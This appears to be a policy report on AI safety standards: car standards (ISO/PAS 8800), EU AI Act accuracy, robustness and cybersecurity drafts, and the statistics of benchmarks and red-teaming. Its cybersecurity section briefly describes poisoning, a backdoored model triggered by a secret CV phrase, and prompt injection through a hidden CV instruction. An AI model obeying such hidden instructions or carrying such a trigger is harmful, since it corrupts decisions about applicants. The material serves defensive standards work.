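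ISO/PAS 8800 likewise expects companies to collect data after release and periodically reassess their safety argument. Suppose the data show that a detector misses people with umbrellas, and the company retrains it. The company would have to repeat its old tests as well as run a new one for umbrellas, because retraining can make the detector worse at cases it used to handle well.

The nuclear, railway and medical industries also use assurance cases, but a well-organised case can still rest on weak evidence. Developers usually write their own cases and have an interest in a favourable conclusion. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that engineers have to fill in and check argument templates by hand, which may take too much work for a large system with several machine learning components.

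### Why road testing isn't enough

One might hope to skip all this by driving the car until the results speak for themselves. A short calculation shows why that is impractical. If the chance of a death in any one mile is *p*, and the miles are independent, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, this chance must be no more than 5%:

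(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for very small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*.

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a self-driving car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. By 2016, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

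That is the best case. If one person died during the test, reaching the same confidence would take about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would be expected to die.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two companies for using the normal distribution in their mileage estimates, because it is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The 275 million figure doesn't depend on that distribution.

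A more practical objection comes from *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers. One participant points out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that rate, they would cover 275 million in about five months. But a fleet that large would normally be cars customers were already using, so the company would be exposing the public to the risk it was trying to measure. A major software update would also make the earlier miles weaker evidence about the new version.

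Road tests are more useful for common harms. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a car would need to drive about 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matches human drivers. For deaths, companies have to combine road data with simulations, component tests and engineering arguments, which is why the assurance case matters so much.

### Provisional documents and their successors

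ISO says in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on how to make the remaining risk acceptably low. The document therefore concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. According to ISO's catalogue, the 172-page document focuses on machine learning but doesn't cover specific methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

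Publishing ISO/PAS 8800 as a publicly available specification (PAS) gave companies something to use while the committee learned what worked. SOTIF took the same route and became a full standard after about three years. On 10 February 2026, only 14 months after publishing ISO/PAS 8800, ISO decided to revise it and registered proposals for two new documents, ISO/PAS 8800-1 on definitions and concepts and ISO/PAS 8800-2 on general requirements (ISO, 2026).

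Both proposals are for another PAS, which suggests that the committee doesn't consider the subject ready for a full standard. JTC 21 has less freedom to wait, because only a full European standard can become a harmonised standard. The Commission's October 2026 proposal to let interim documents support conformity could give JTC 21 a similar intermediate step.

SC 42 is doing similar work for all industries. Its technical report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, classifies uses of AI partly by whether the AI performs a function itself or acts as a safety mechanism for something else. It also classifies AI technologies by how well existing safety standards apply to them, and those standards are enough for the easiest class.

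The report's successor, the TS 22440 series, will have one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. According to ETUC, all three were still under development in November 2025. Once they are published, a manufacturer of lifts or factory robots could use them without waiting for its own industry to write an equivalent of ISO/PAS 8800.

### Have these standards made cars safer?

There is little evidence that car safety standards such as ISO 26262 have reduced deaths or injuries. Salay and colleagues credit ISO 26262 with helping the industry approach safety more systematically, but that change in practice does not show that accidents fell.

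Any effect of ISO 26262 would be hard to see in national crash statistics. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that human error causes more than 90% of American crashes. If so, the standard could prevent most electronic failures and still barely change the total. Cars also gained better brakes and driver assistance while companies were adopting it. A more useful study would compare recalls for electronic faults between suppliers that adopted the standard early and those that adopted it late. ISO/PAS 8800 is too new for such a study.

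Critics also doubt that the standards cover the hardest step, which is translating the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error limits for its AI. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already done this. Nobody has done it for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but may ask the driver to take over.

A regulator may know what death rate it would accept without knowing whether that means a detector can miss 7% of pedestrians or 0.07%, because one missed image rarely causes a crash. The danger depends on how often pedestrians appear, how many images in a row the detector misses, and whether another sensor notices the person.

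### Limits of the car analogy

Cars have several advantages over general-purpose models, the first of which is a bounded task. Borg and colleagues could list the roads, weather and speeds their system had to handle, and its assurance case was still large. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't make a similar list, because the same model may be used to write software and to answer medical questions.

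Another advantage of car safety is that governments count road deaths and estimate how far people drive, so carmakers can use the death rate for human drivers as a benchmark. Kalra and Paddock cite a study suggesting that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes may go unreported. But nobody keeps even comparable records of harmful advice from chatbots, or of how often human advisers make the same mistakes.

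The formula 3/*p* applies to conversations too. Three million independent conversations without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. A popular chatbot would reach that number quickly, but somebody would have to recognise every failure. The conversations also wouldn't be independent if thousands of users copied the same jailbreak from a website. SOTIF is little help with jailbreaks because it excludes deliberate attacks.

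Carmakers also have long experience dividing responsibility with suppliers. They can give a supplier a safety requirement and demand evidence that the part meets it, and they may face recalls and lawsuits if the part fails. A company that builds on another firm's closed model, as the hiring company does, often can't set requirements for how the developer trains it.

The car industry now has this problem too. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines language models in vehicles and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. One hazard it analyses is that the car steers too late because the model responds slowly. Another problem is value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 covers in only a few short sections. The standard also excludes the development of AI outside the vehicle, such as a language model on a company's servers, although developers without guidance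 of their own can use it as a reference.

The comparison works better for many of the high-risk systems that JTC 21 is writing standards for. A program that looks for tuberculosis in X-rays has a defined task, and doctors can eventually confirm who was ill. A hiring tool also has a defined task, but its errors are harder to confirm. For general-purpose models, the assurance case is probably the easiest part to borrow, because it can combine many kinds of evidence. But reviewers would have to judge it without the accident records and defined operating conditions that carmakers have.

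## What research is missing for EU standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity?

Article 15 of the AI Act contains the requirements closest to those of the car standards. High-risk AI systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently in all three respects throughout their lifecycle.

For accuracy, companies must state their metrics and results in the instructions for use. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that their technical documentation must also justify the metrics and give the accuracy for relevant groups of people. For robustness, systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a system keeps learning after release, the company must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data the system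 later learns from. For cybersecurity, systems must resist outsiders who try to change how they behave, and Article 15 of the AI Act lists five kinds of attack.

Article 15 gives no numbers for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it unclear whether anyone was developing them.

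### How accuracy and robustness came last

JTC 21 originally planned a single framework standard for trustworthy AI. *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard*, a page from the EU-funded standards project StandICT.eu, describes the framework as an entry point to more detailed standards on subjects such as robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity. The framework, prEN 18229, now has five parts.

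According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), work on Part 1 began in April 2024. An entry from the Serbian standards body, ISS (2025), shows that Part 1 then covered logging, transparency and human oversight. In 2025 DIN listed a new Part 2 on accuracy and robustness, and ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025) gave 6 January 2026 as the closing date for comments on it. JTC 21 then reused the Part 2 number for another subject. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists Part 2 as "Transparency", while DIN still shows the old title with a description of the new contents.

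| Part of prEN 18229 | Current subject | Project began | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | April 2024 | Dated 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | 2025, as accuracy and robustness | German edition dated January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | 29 May 2026 | German enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | 4 August 2026 | None listed |
| 5 | Robustness | 4 August 2026 | None listed |

The renumbering has already made some official guidance outdated. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has a non-binding guide on robustness for companies to use until the harmonised standards arrive. The guide lists prEN 18229-2 as the coming standard on accuracy and robustness, but that number now belongs to a draft on transparency.

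A shortage of people is the best-documented reason for the delay. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, online by early February 2026, said the organisers were "urgently looking for experts". One working group is responsible for all five parts of prEN 18229, so its members also had to write about logging, transparency and human oversight. Cybersecurity has its own working group, which had a complete draft ready for enquiry in May 2026.

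Missing research explains less of the delay than one might expect. The cybersecurity group finished its draft even though defences against attacks on AI are at least as unsettled as methods for measuring accuracy. A committee can always write a procedure and leave the difficult choices to companies. However, missing research may have contributed to the shortage of people, because few experts have measured robustness in finished products and can also spare time for committee work.

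In 2024 JRC reported that disagreements over new projects and their scope had also delayed JTC 21's work. But registering a new part doesn't have to take long. DIN dates the start of Part 3 to 29 May 2026, and its draft came out ten weeks later, presumably because the group had already written much of the text for Part 1. The split probably let work on human oversight go ahead without waiting for the other subjects. DIN's entries for accuracy and robustness list no drafts, which suggests that those texts weren't ready when the committee registered the projects.

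On this evidence, the shortage of people was probably the main cause, and procedure a smaller one. Missing science will matter more for what the standards can require. The standards will also be hard to finish on time. At the pace of EN 18286, both enquiries would have to open by mid-December 2026 for the Commission to cite the standards before the first high-risk duties apply.

The two parts have a lot to add to existing documents. In 2023, the JRC's *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* found that the international standards under consideration only partially covered the Act's requirements. A year later, the JRC noted that ISO/IEC standards were starting to cover some robustness techniques, but only for certain types of AI system.

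### Accuracy: four choices

A company can make a system look more or less accurate without changing it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show this with programs that look for melanoma. They identify four choices that determine the result: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what score is good enough.

**Metrics.** The makers of one app that checks moles for melanoma claimed it was 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that a program could score about as well by calling every mole harmless. The invented example below compares such a program (A) with two that do look for cancer, on 10,000 moles of which 20 are melanomas.

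| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, out of 20 | 0 | 18 | 12 |
| Harmless moles flagged, out of 9,980 | 0 | 500 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 95.0% | 99.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 92.5% | 79.8% |
| F1 score | 0 | 0.07 | 0.39 |

Accuracy is the share of all moles that the program classifies correctly. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas found and the share of harmless moles correctly cleared. The F1 score combines recall (the share of melanomas found) with precision (the share of flagged moles that are melanomas). A different program ranks first on each metric. All three are common in machine learning, so a standard that only required "a recognised metric" would let a company choose the one on which its product scores best.

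**Balance.** To choose between B and C, someone has to decide how bad a missed melanoma is compared with an unnecessary referral. If one missed melanoma is as bad as *U* unnecessary referrals, the total harm is 2*U* + 500 from B and 8*U* + 30 from C, so B is better when *U* is above about 78. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that using any such factor is controversial, because some people reject any exchange rate between a patient's death and a clinic's efficiency. But a company that relies on plain accuracy also uses one, since accuracy counts both errors equally.

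Combined scores can hide this judgment. A version of the F score has a parameter, β, that gives recall more weight, but its effect is not linear. With β = 2, often described as making recall twice as important, C still beats B easily. B only scores higher when β is above about 6.7. An auditor who saw the final score would have trouble working out what the company had assumed about patients. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore favour reporting metrics separately. Without any new research, a standard could go further and require the four basic counts (correct and incorrect results for moles with and without cancer), from which anyone could recalculate the scores.

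**Measurement.** The test in the example has 10,000 moles but only 20 melanomas. Finding 18 of them gives a recall of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. Narrowing the interval to 3 percentage points either way would take about 380 melanomas, or about 190,000 randomly chosen moles. The company would need that many again for each group it wanted to report on with the same precision.

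Researchers add known cancer cases to a test set so that they can use a smaller set. This makes cancer more common in the test than in the clinic, so they have to recalculate precision and accuracy using the clinic's cancer rate.

If a company has several photographs of each patient and divides them at random between training and test data, the same person can appear in both, which makes the program look better than it will be with new patients. Dividing the photographs by patient avoids this but makes it harder to balance the test set for factors such as camera type. A test set can also match the population's proportions of women and of Black patients and still include almost no Black women.

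The right threshold depends on what the program replaces. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while other patients see a specialist only if their general practitioner notices a suspicious mole. A program that took over the dermatologists' checks would have to perform better than they do, but one that only helped general practitioners could be useful with a lower score.

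Machine learning papers usually compare models with one another on a shared dataset, whereas the EU AI Act requires a judgment about one system in a particular use. To judge a cancer-detection program, for example, researchers would have to compare it with current practice in the same clinics and follow the patients long enough to learn who had cancer.

More specialised documents may not fill the gap. The JRC expected documents on computer vision and language processing to contain specific requirements for some applications. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe the two such documents in JTC 21's programme as technical reports, which can't contain requirements. They also doubt that documents like these would give explicit guidance on the value judgments.

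### Robustness: what counts as a realistic change?

The ISO/IEC definition of robustness covers "any circumstances", so a usable standard has to narrow it down. Tamponi and colleagues argue that three things determine which changes to test:

- the use, because a self-driving car needs protection against deliberate attacks that an epidemiologist's forecasting model may never face
- the data, because images suffer from blur and bad weather, while text suffers from typos and changes of style
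- the model, because design choices can trade one strength for another (batch normalisation, a common training technique, improves accuracy but makes some models easier to attack)

They want each domain to have a list of possible disturbances, with causes and suggested remedies. Researchers could start on these lists before JTC 21 finishes Part 5, because the lists depend on how people use the systems, not on the wording of the standard.

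Much of the technical literature starts from a narrower, mathematical property. Let *f*(*x*) be the system's output for an input *x*, and let ε be the largest change to consider. The system is locally robust at *x* if:

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a chosen measure of distance, such as the largest change to any pixel. For an X-ray, the property means that no combination of pixel changes up to ε can alter the diagnosis.

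**Formal methods** can prove this property, find a counterexample or give an inconclusive answer. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023) explains how to use them.

A very small model shows how this works. Suppose a program calculates a score of 3*a* − 2*b* from two measurements and reports a tumour if the score is above zero. For a patient with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, the score is 0.8. If each measurement can change by up to ε, the worst case is a lower *a* and a higher *b*:

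3(0.6 − ε) − 2(0.5 + ε) = 0.8 − 5ε

The score stays above zero as long as ε is below 0.16. With ε = 0.1, the company has a proof that covers infinitely many inputs. With ε = 0.2, the same calculation gives a counterexample, because the score can fall to −0.2.

Larger networks have too many interacting parts for an exact calculation like this, so some methods track only a range of possible values at each step. Suppose one part of a network adds *a* and another subtracts it, leaving a score of 0.1 whatever the value of *a*. If *a* can be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, a method that treats the two steps separately will calculate that the score could be as low as 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.1 = −0.1. The method therefore can't prove that the output stays the same, even though it always does. ISO/IEC acknowledges that formal methods can be difficult to apply to large networks, and especially to the self-attention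 layers of transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

A proof of local robustness also covers only one input at a time. In the standard's example, a network must still recognise a picture of a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees, and a proof for that picture doesn't apply to others. Global properties, which cover all possible inputs, are easier to define where each input has a clear meaning, as in systems that prevent aircraft collisions. It is much harder to specify which combinations of pixels make a valid X-ray.

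**Statistical methods** estimate how often a system fails by testing samples. They can handle larger systems and more varied changes. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025), a draft standard, describes several. A company can compare performance on normal and altered data. It can also make one specific change, such as swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typos, and count how often the output changes.

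The draft also describes ways to estimate the probability of rare failures. These methods are "not sound", meaning they don't guarantee the absence of failures. If a company tests 3,000 random changes and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such changes cause one. That may be good enough for camera noise, but an attacker will search for the few changes that do cause failures.

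Under the draft, companies must set their thresholds before the assessment and justify them. They must also test disturbances separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. Ten kinds of disturbance give 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the draft doesn't specify which of these are meaningful.

Neither kind of method can determine which changes are realistic. A different X-ray machine may alter every pixel by more than ε without changing what a doctor sees, while a change smaller than ε might remove a faint tumour. In text, adding the word "not" can reverse the correct answer, whereas a paraphrase can replace almost every word and keep the meaning. A company can therefore prove that its system is stable under a set of changes that has little to do with those its users will encounter. Such a proof also doesn't show that the system is accurate, since the melanoma program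 that calls every mole harmless never changes its answer and is therefore robust for any ε.

The missing research would measure how inputs vary in each kind of use. For chest X-rays, researchers could record differences in exposure, positioning and equipment at 50 hospitals over a year and publish how common each one is. Companies could then use formal methods to check small, well-defined changes, and test on statistical samples of the recorded differences. Some existing benchmarks are a start. WILDS, for example, tests how well models perform when data shifts, such as when the mix of people it describes changes. Tamponi and colleagues warn that a benchmark can become obsolete within months, so someone would have to pay for updates.

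Feedback loops need separate research. Suppose a hiring tool learns from recruiters' decisions about the applicants it shortlisted. It gets no evidence about good applicants it rejected, so each new version may repeat the mistake. The draft of Part 3 requires testing a continuously learning network on both new and old data. These tests can show that an update made the system worse at older cases, but they will miss this bias if the test data also come only from shortlisted applicants.

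### Cybersecurity under prEN 18282

The May 2026 enquiry draft from CEN covers weaknesses specific to AI and leaves ordinary computer security to other standards. A company first describes how and where its system operates and what an attacker might target. It then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, chooses measures, tests them and documents the results. These results feed into the company's general risk management.

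The measures address the five kinds of attack in Article 15. The examples here are for a hiring tool:

| Attack | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The attacker manipulates data that the system learns from or retrieves | Someone submits hundreds of fake CVs so that the tool learns to favour one college |
| Model poisoning | The attacker tampers with a pre-trained component | A downloaded language model gives high scores to any CV with a secret phrase |
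| Evasion | The attacker designs an input that causes a mistake | An applicant finds slight changes of wording that raise the score |
| Confidentiality attack | The attacker extracts information about the data, model or instructions | A rival works out whose CVs the company used for training |
| Exploiting model flaws | The attacker uses a weakness the model already has | Applicants discover that the tool overrates very long CVs |

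For each kind of attack, the draft has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. Against data poisoning, the hiring company might restrict who can add training data (prevent) and look for sudden groups of similar CVs (detect). If it found fake CVs, it could stop retraining (respond), then remove them and train a clean version (resolve). "Control" in the draft means limiting the consequences over time, for instance by having a recruiter read a sample of rejected CVs.

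The draft spends about eleven pages on the five attacks but only about one on threats specific to generative models. Its definitions do include prompt injection, such as a hidden instruction in a CV telling a language model to rank the applicant first.

The draft uses the Act's definition of risk, but it defines "cybersecurity risk" separately, as potential loss or disruption, with a note about harm "to an organization". JTC 21 had already objected to much the same idea in ISO/IEC 42001. The draft's introduction does mention health, safety and fundamental rights, so a clearer note would probably solve the problem.

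Testing has its own clause, with headings for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, model flaws and tests that combine several attacks. Companies also have to consider what an attacker knows about the system. The scope says the document provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but the introduction says that techniques are still evolving and are more mature for some systems than for others. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the company can use an alternative and justify it in its documentation. An auditor then has to judge whether the alternative is as good, often without research that compares the two.

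### What defences can deliver

Current defences can make many attacks harder, but few offer guarantees. Developers can defend against evasion by including attacked examples in the training data, which helps with similar attacks but often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Tamponi and colleagues note that poor-quality training data can also make a system look more robust than it is when testers use weaker attacks. Formal methods can guarantee that input changes below a set size won't alter the system's output, but attackers can make larger changes.

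Defences against poisoning usually look for unusual training examples, so an attacker who knows the detection method can try to make the poisoned examples look ordinary. Differential privacy offers something closer to a guarantee for confidentiality. It adds random noise during training to limit how much anyone can learn about a single person's data, but it usually makes the model less accurate. Defences are weakest against prompt injection, as the comments on NIST's request about agents suggested.

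JTC 21 can therefore ask for much firmer evidence on "control" than on "prevent". A company can show that the model has no access to the email system, or that a recruiter sees the original document before rejecting anyone, but nobody can currently show that a language model will ignore every hidden instruction in a CV.

Acceptance criteria are also hard to set because attackers can try again. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

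1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>

An attacker whose attempts each have a 1% chance of success has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real attackers may do better, because they learn from their failures. A useful criterion would therefore specify the number of attempts, the time available and the attacker's knowledge as well as the success rate. To justify those figures, committees need data on how quickly success rises with effort, which an average success rate doesn't show.

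### Studies that would fill the gaps

| Requirement | Missing result | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Justify the accuracy metric | How much harm each kind of error causes | Follow people after missed cases and false alarms, and ask patients and doctors how they weigh the two |
| Report accuracy for relevant groups | How many cases a combined group, such as older Black women, needs for a reliable score | Pool data from several hospitals, then repeat the analysis with smaller samples to see when the results become unstable |
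| Choose an accuracy threshold | How well current practice works | Compare staff with and without the system at the same sites |
| Test robustness to realistic changes | Which changes occur, how often and how strongly | Record inputs at many sites for a year and publish the variation for each use |
| Test combinations of changes | Which combinations cause failures that separate tests miss | Test all pairs of common changes on several systems and look for recurring failures |
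| Limit feedback loops | How quickly bias grows, and which remedies slow it | Retrain copies of a system on its own decisions, while collecting outcomes for a random sample of people it would have rejected |
| Detect poisoned data | Whether detectors work against attackers who know about them | Give defenders a mixture of clean and poisoned datasets without telling them which are which |
| Resist evasion and prompt injection | How success rises with attempts, time and knowledge | Have independent teams attack the same systems with different budgets |
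| Protect training data | Whether test scores predict what outsiders can extract | Put invented personal records in the training data and ask outside teams to recover them |
| Justify an alternative security measure | Which measures give similar protection | Have several laboratories test the usual measure and the alternative on the same systems |

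## Which evaluation and red-teaming methods can be standardised?

Many of the studies that would fill the gaps in Article 15 depend on tests that different laboratories can run in the same way. Committees can already standardise much of how to run and report such tests, but not yet how hard testers should try to make a model fail or what a score implies about harm. The main efforts so far are SC 42's ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI and NIST's guidance on evaluating language models.

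### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

| Part | Subject | Latest listed status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | Draft dated 2026, apparently the second one put to a vote |
| 7 | Red teaming | Approved project since April 2025, still at that stage in summer 2026 |
| 8 | Quality assessment of text-generating systems | Approved project, with a working group draft by mid-2026 |

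All four are technical specifications, so they can't give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

ISO (2025) based Part 2 on ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an older series on software testing, and added detail on how to apply it to AI. Ordinary software tests usually compare an output with one expected result, which is difficult for a chatbot that can word a correct answer in many ways. According to ISO (2026), Part 3 covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation, and its scope includes the ordinary software that interacts with the AI.

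Part 7 is meant to apply to any kind of AI technology. ISO says it covers red-teaming terms, ways to identify risks and routes of attack, and methods for planning and carrying out an exercise. DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* assigns it to a joint group of SC 42 and SC 7, the international committee for software engineering.

Part 8 covers systems that take text prompts and produce text. ISO treats safety as one aspect of these systems' quality, and plans to include red teaming, the interpretation of results and documentation in Part 8. Part 8 builds on Part 7, which isn't finished.

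A standard that covers both red teaming and benchmarks has to keep their results separate. A benchmark gives every model the same prompts and estimates how often something happens. Red teamers change their approach after each failed attack because they are looking for anything that works. If 12 of their 400 attempts succeed, that 3% doesn't estimate a general failure rate, because each attempt depended on what they had learned from earlier ones. Part 7 could usefully specify what red teamers must record, such as their access, skills and time. If it also listed the attacks, companies could prepare for them, and the exercise would become a benchmark.

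### How MLCommons joined the work

MLCommons is a nonprofit consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Its safety benchmark, AILuminate, has 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories. MLCommons keeps some prompts hidden and releases others for practice, and uses specially trained models to judge the tested system's answers.

MLCommons took part in an SC 42 plenary in Sydney and now contributes to Part 8, where it hopes to use its experience of designing benchmarks and keeping them relevant as models improve. It also contributes to ISO/IEC 42003, which will advise companies on putting ISO/IEC 42001 into practice. There, it wants companies to use benchmarks throughout a system's life, not only right before release.

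Singapore may have been a useful ally to MLCommons. It put Part 8 forward and hosted the April 2026 plenary where, according to Indiplomacy, more than 250 experts were due to discuss the proposal. MLCommons develops AILuminate with the AI Verify Foundation, which a Singaporean government agency set up. However, MLCommons describes only its own participation and doesn't credit the partnership with any influence on the text.

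Parts 2 and 3 cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples of standardised testing, which is good publicity but doesn't oblige any company to run them. MLCommons reports that it is contributing to Part 8, but not which of its practices the working group has accepted. Few university groups can match MLCommons's practical experience with hidden test sets. But it also has an interest in clauses that suit its own benchmarks, so other experts should check that a competing benchmark could meet those clauses too.

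Researchers can contribute through MLCommons's AI Risk and Reliability working group without joining a national standards body.

### NIST AI 800-2 and the guidance built on it

NIST released the initial draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026. It covers automatically scored benchmarks and is mainly for technical staff who test models. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), evaluators should first record what they want to measure and how they will use the result. They should then choose a benchmark that measures this, or acknowledge that theirs is only a proxy. The draft also recommends reporting uncertainty and not generalising beyond the test. It treats whether to give a model internet access as an especially important choice, because the model might look up the answers.

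Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft focuses too much on average accuracy. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models and recommends repeating every task. The draft treats repetition mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

Repeated runs can reveal differences between agents with the same score. Two agents could each score 70%, one by always succeeding on the same 70% of tasks and the other by having a 70% chance of success on every task. Over five runs, the first would succeed every time on 70% of tasks, but the second would do so on only about 17% (0.7<sup>5</sup>). A company could keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but it couldn't do this with the second. The researchers at Princeton University call their findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks, but the case for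 repeated runs doesn't depend on their results.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, published guidance for outside evaluators that builds on NIST's draft. *Best Practice* (2026) still links to the initial version of AI 800-2. It followed discussions that NIST hosted in San Diego in December 2025, where participants reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations. The network moved much faster than SC 42, which by then had spent more than a year on Part 7 without reaching a committee draft. However, the network had an easier task, because its guidance is voluntary and didn't have to pass a series of national votes.

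### What NIST AI 800-3 adds about statistics

NIST AI 800-3, a report published in February 2026, covers how to analyse benchmark results. Its central distinction, as NIST's *New Report* explains, is between benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the test questions, and generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 chemistry questions. If a buyer cares only about those questions, the main uncertainty is whether the model would give the same answers again. Using the score to judge how well the model answers chemistry questions in general adds further uncertainty, because a different set of 200 might have produced a different score. So even when one model is clearly better than another on the benchmark, there may not be good evidence that it is better at similar questions.

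The report also recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, a statistical technique that is common in other fields. In a simple version, the probability *p* of a correct answer depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

One statistical technique estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then uses the difference to calculate the chance of a correct answer. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. NIST used the technique on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. It often gave narrower margins of error than simple averages. It also showed that one science benchmark's own difficulty labels had little to do with how difficult the questions were for the models.

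The technique needs more assumptions than an average, and NIST calls it only one promising approach, so a standard shouldn't require it.

### Requirements that are ready now

NIST's documents and the network's guidance contain enough for useful clauses on five subjects.

| Subject | What a clause could require |
|---|---|
| Reporting | State the purpose of the test, what it measures and what it leaves out |
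| Sampling | Describe how evaluators chose the items and how often they ran each one |
| Uncertainty | Give a confidence interval, the method behind it and the population it covers |
| Grader validation | Compare automatic judgments with human ones and report both kinds of error |
| Records | Keep full logs, the model version, the provider, the code, the prompts and all settings |

These requirements would still make sense after a new model or benchmark came out. The records need to be detailed because a model's name doesn't identify exactly what the evaluators tested. The network warns that different providers may serve the same model with different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save money. Results can also vary even when evaluators set the model's randomness to zero, and what a score measures depends on whether the safety filters were on.

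Validating an automatic grader takes more care than the guidance suggests. The network recommends comparing its judgments with human ones on a representative sample. But if only 3% of attacks succeed, such a sample of 50 answers will contain one or two successful attacks, which is far too few to estimate how many the grader misses.

False alarms matter too. A grader that wrongly marks 2% of failed attacks as successful would report about eight false successes in 400 attempts. By the same 3/*p* rule used for car deaths, people would have to check about 300 failed attacks and find no mistakes to show with 95% confidence that the grader's false alarm rate is below 1%. A good clause would therefore require people to check every answer the grader flags, plus a large random sample of the rest.

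### Twelve successful attacks in 400 attempts

Suppose a laboratory picks 400 prompts at random from a large library of known attacks and tries each one once on a chatbot. Twelve succeed, which is 3%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the uncertainty as:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.03, *n* = 400 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, this is (0.0348 ± 0.0174) / 1.0096, or roughly 1.7% to 5.2%. A standard should name the method, because some common ones work badly for rare events. If no attack succeeded, the simplest textbook formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, which would wrongly imply that the laboratory had proved the chatbot perfectly safe. The Wilson interval would run from 0% to about 1%.

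The calculation also assumes that the 400 attempts are independent. If the laboratory had instead tried 40 prompts ten times each, it would have learned less, because a prompt that works once will often work again. With a correlation of 0.5 between attempts that use the same prompt, 400 attempts provide only about as much information as 73 independent ones (400 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)), and the interval widens to roughly 0.9% to 9.8%. Two laboratories could both report "12 successes in 400 attempts" even though one estimate is this much less precise, so a standard should require laboratories to report the number of distinct prompts as well as the total number of attempts.

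Even the best version of this test covers only attacks like those in the library. If the library contains only single messages in English, the test doesn't measure how the chatbot handles attacks spread over a long conversation, or attacks in Welsh. Suppose the library represents 80% of the attacks the chatbot will face, 3% of those succeed, and the success rate of the other 20% is unknown. The overall success rate could be anything from 2.4% (if none of the others succeed) to 22.4% (if all of them do).

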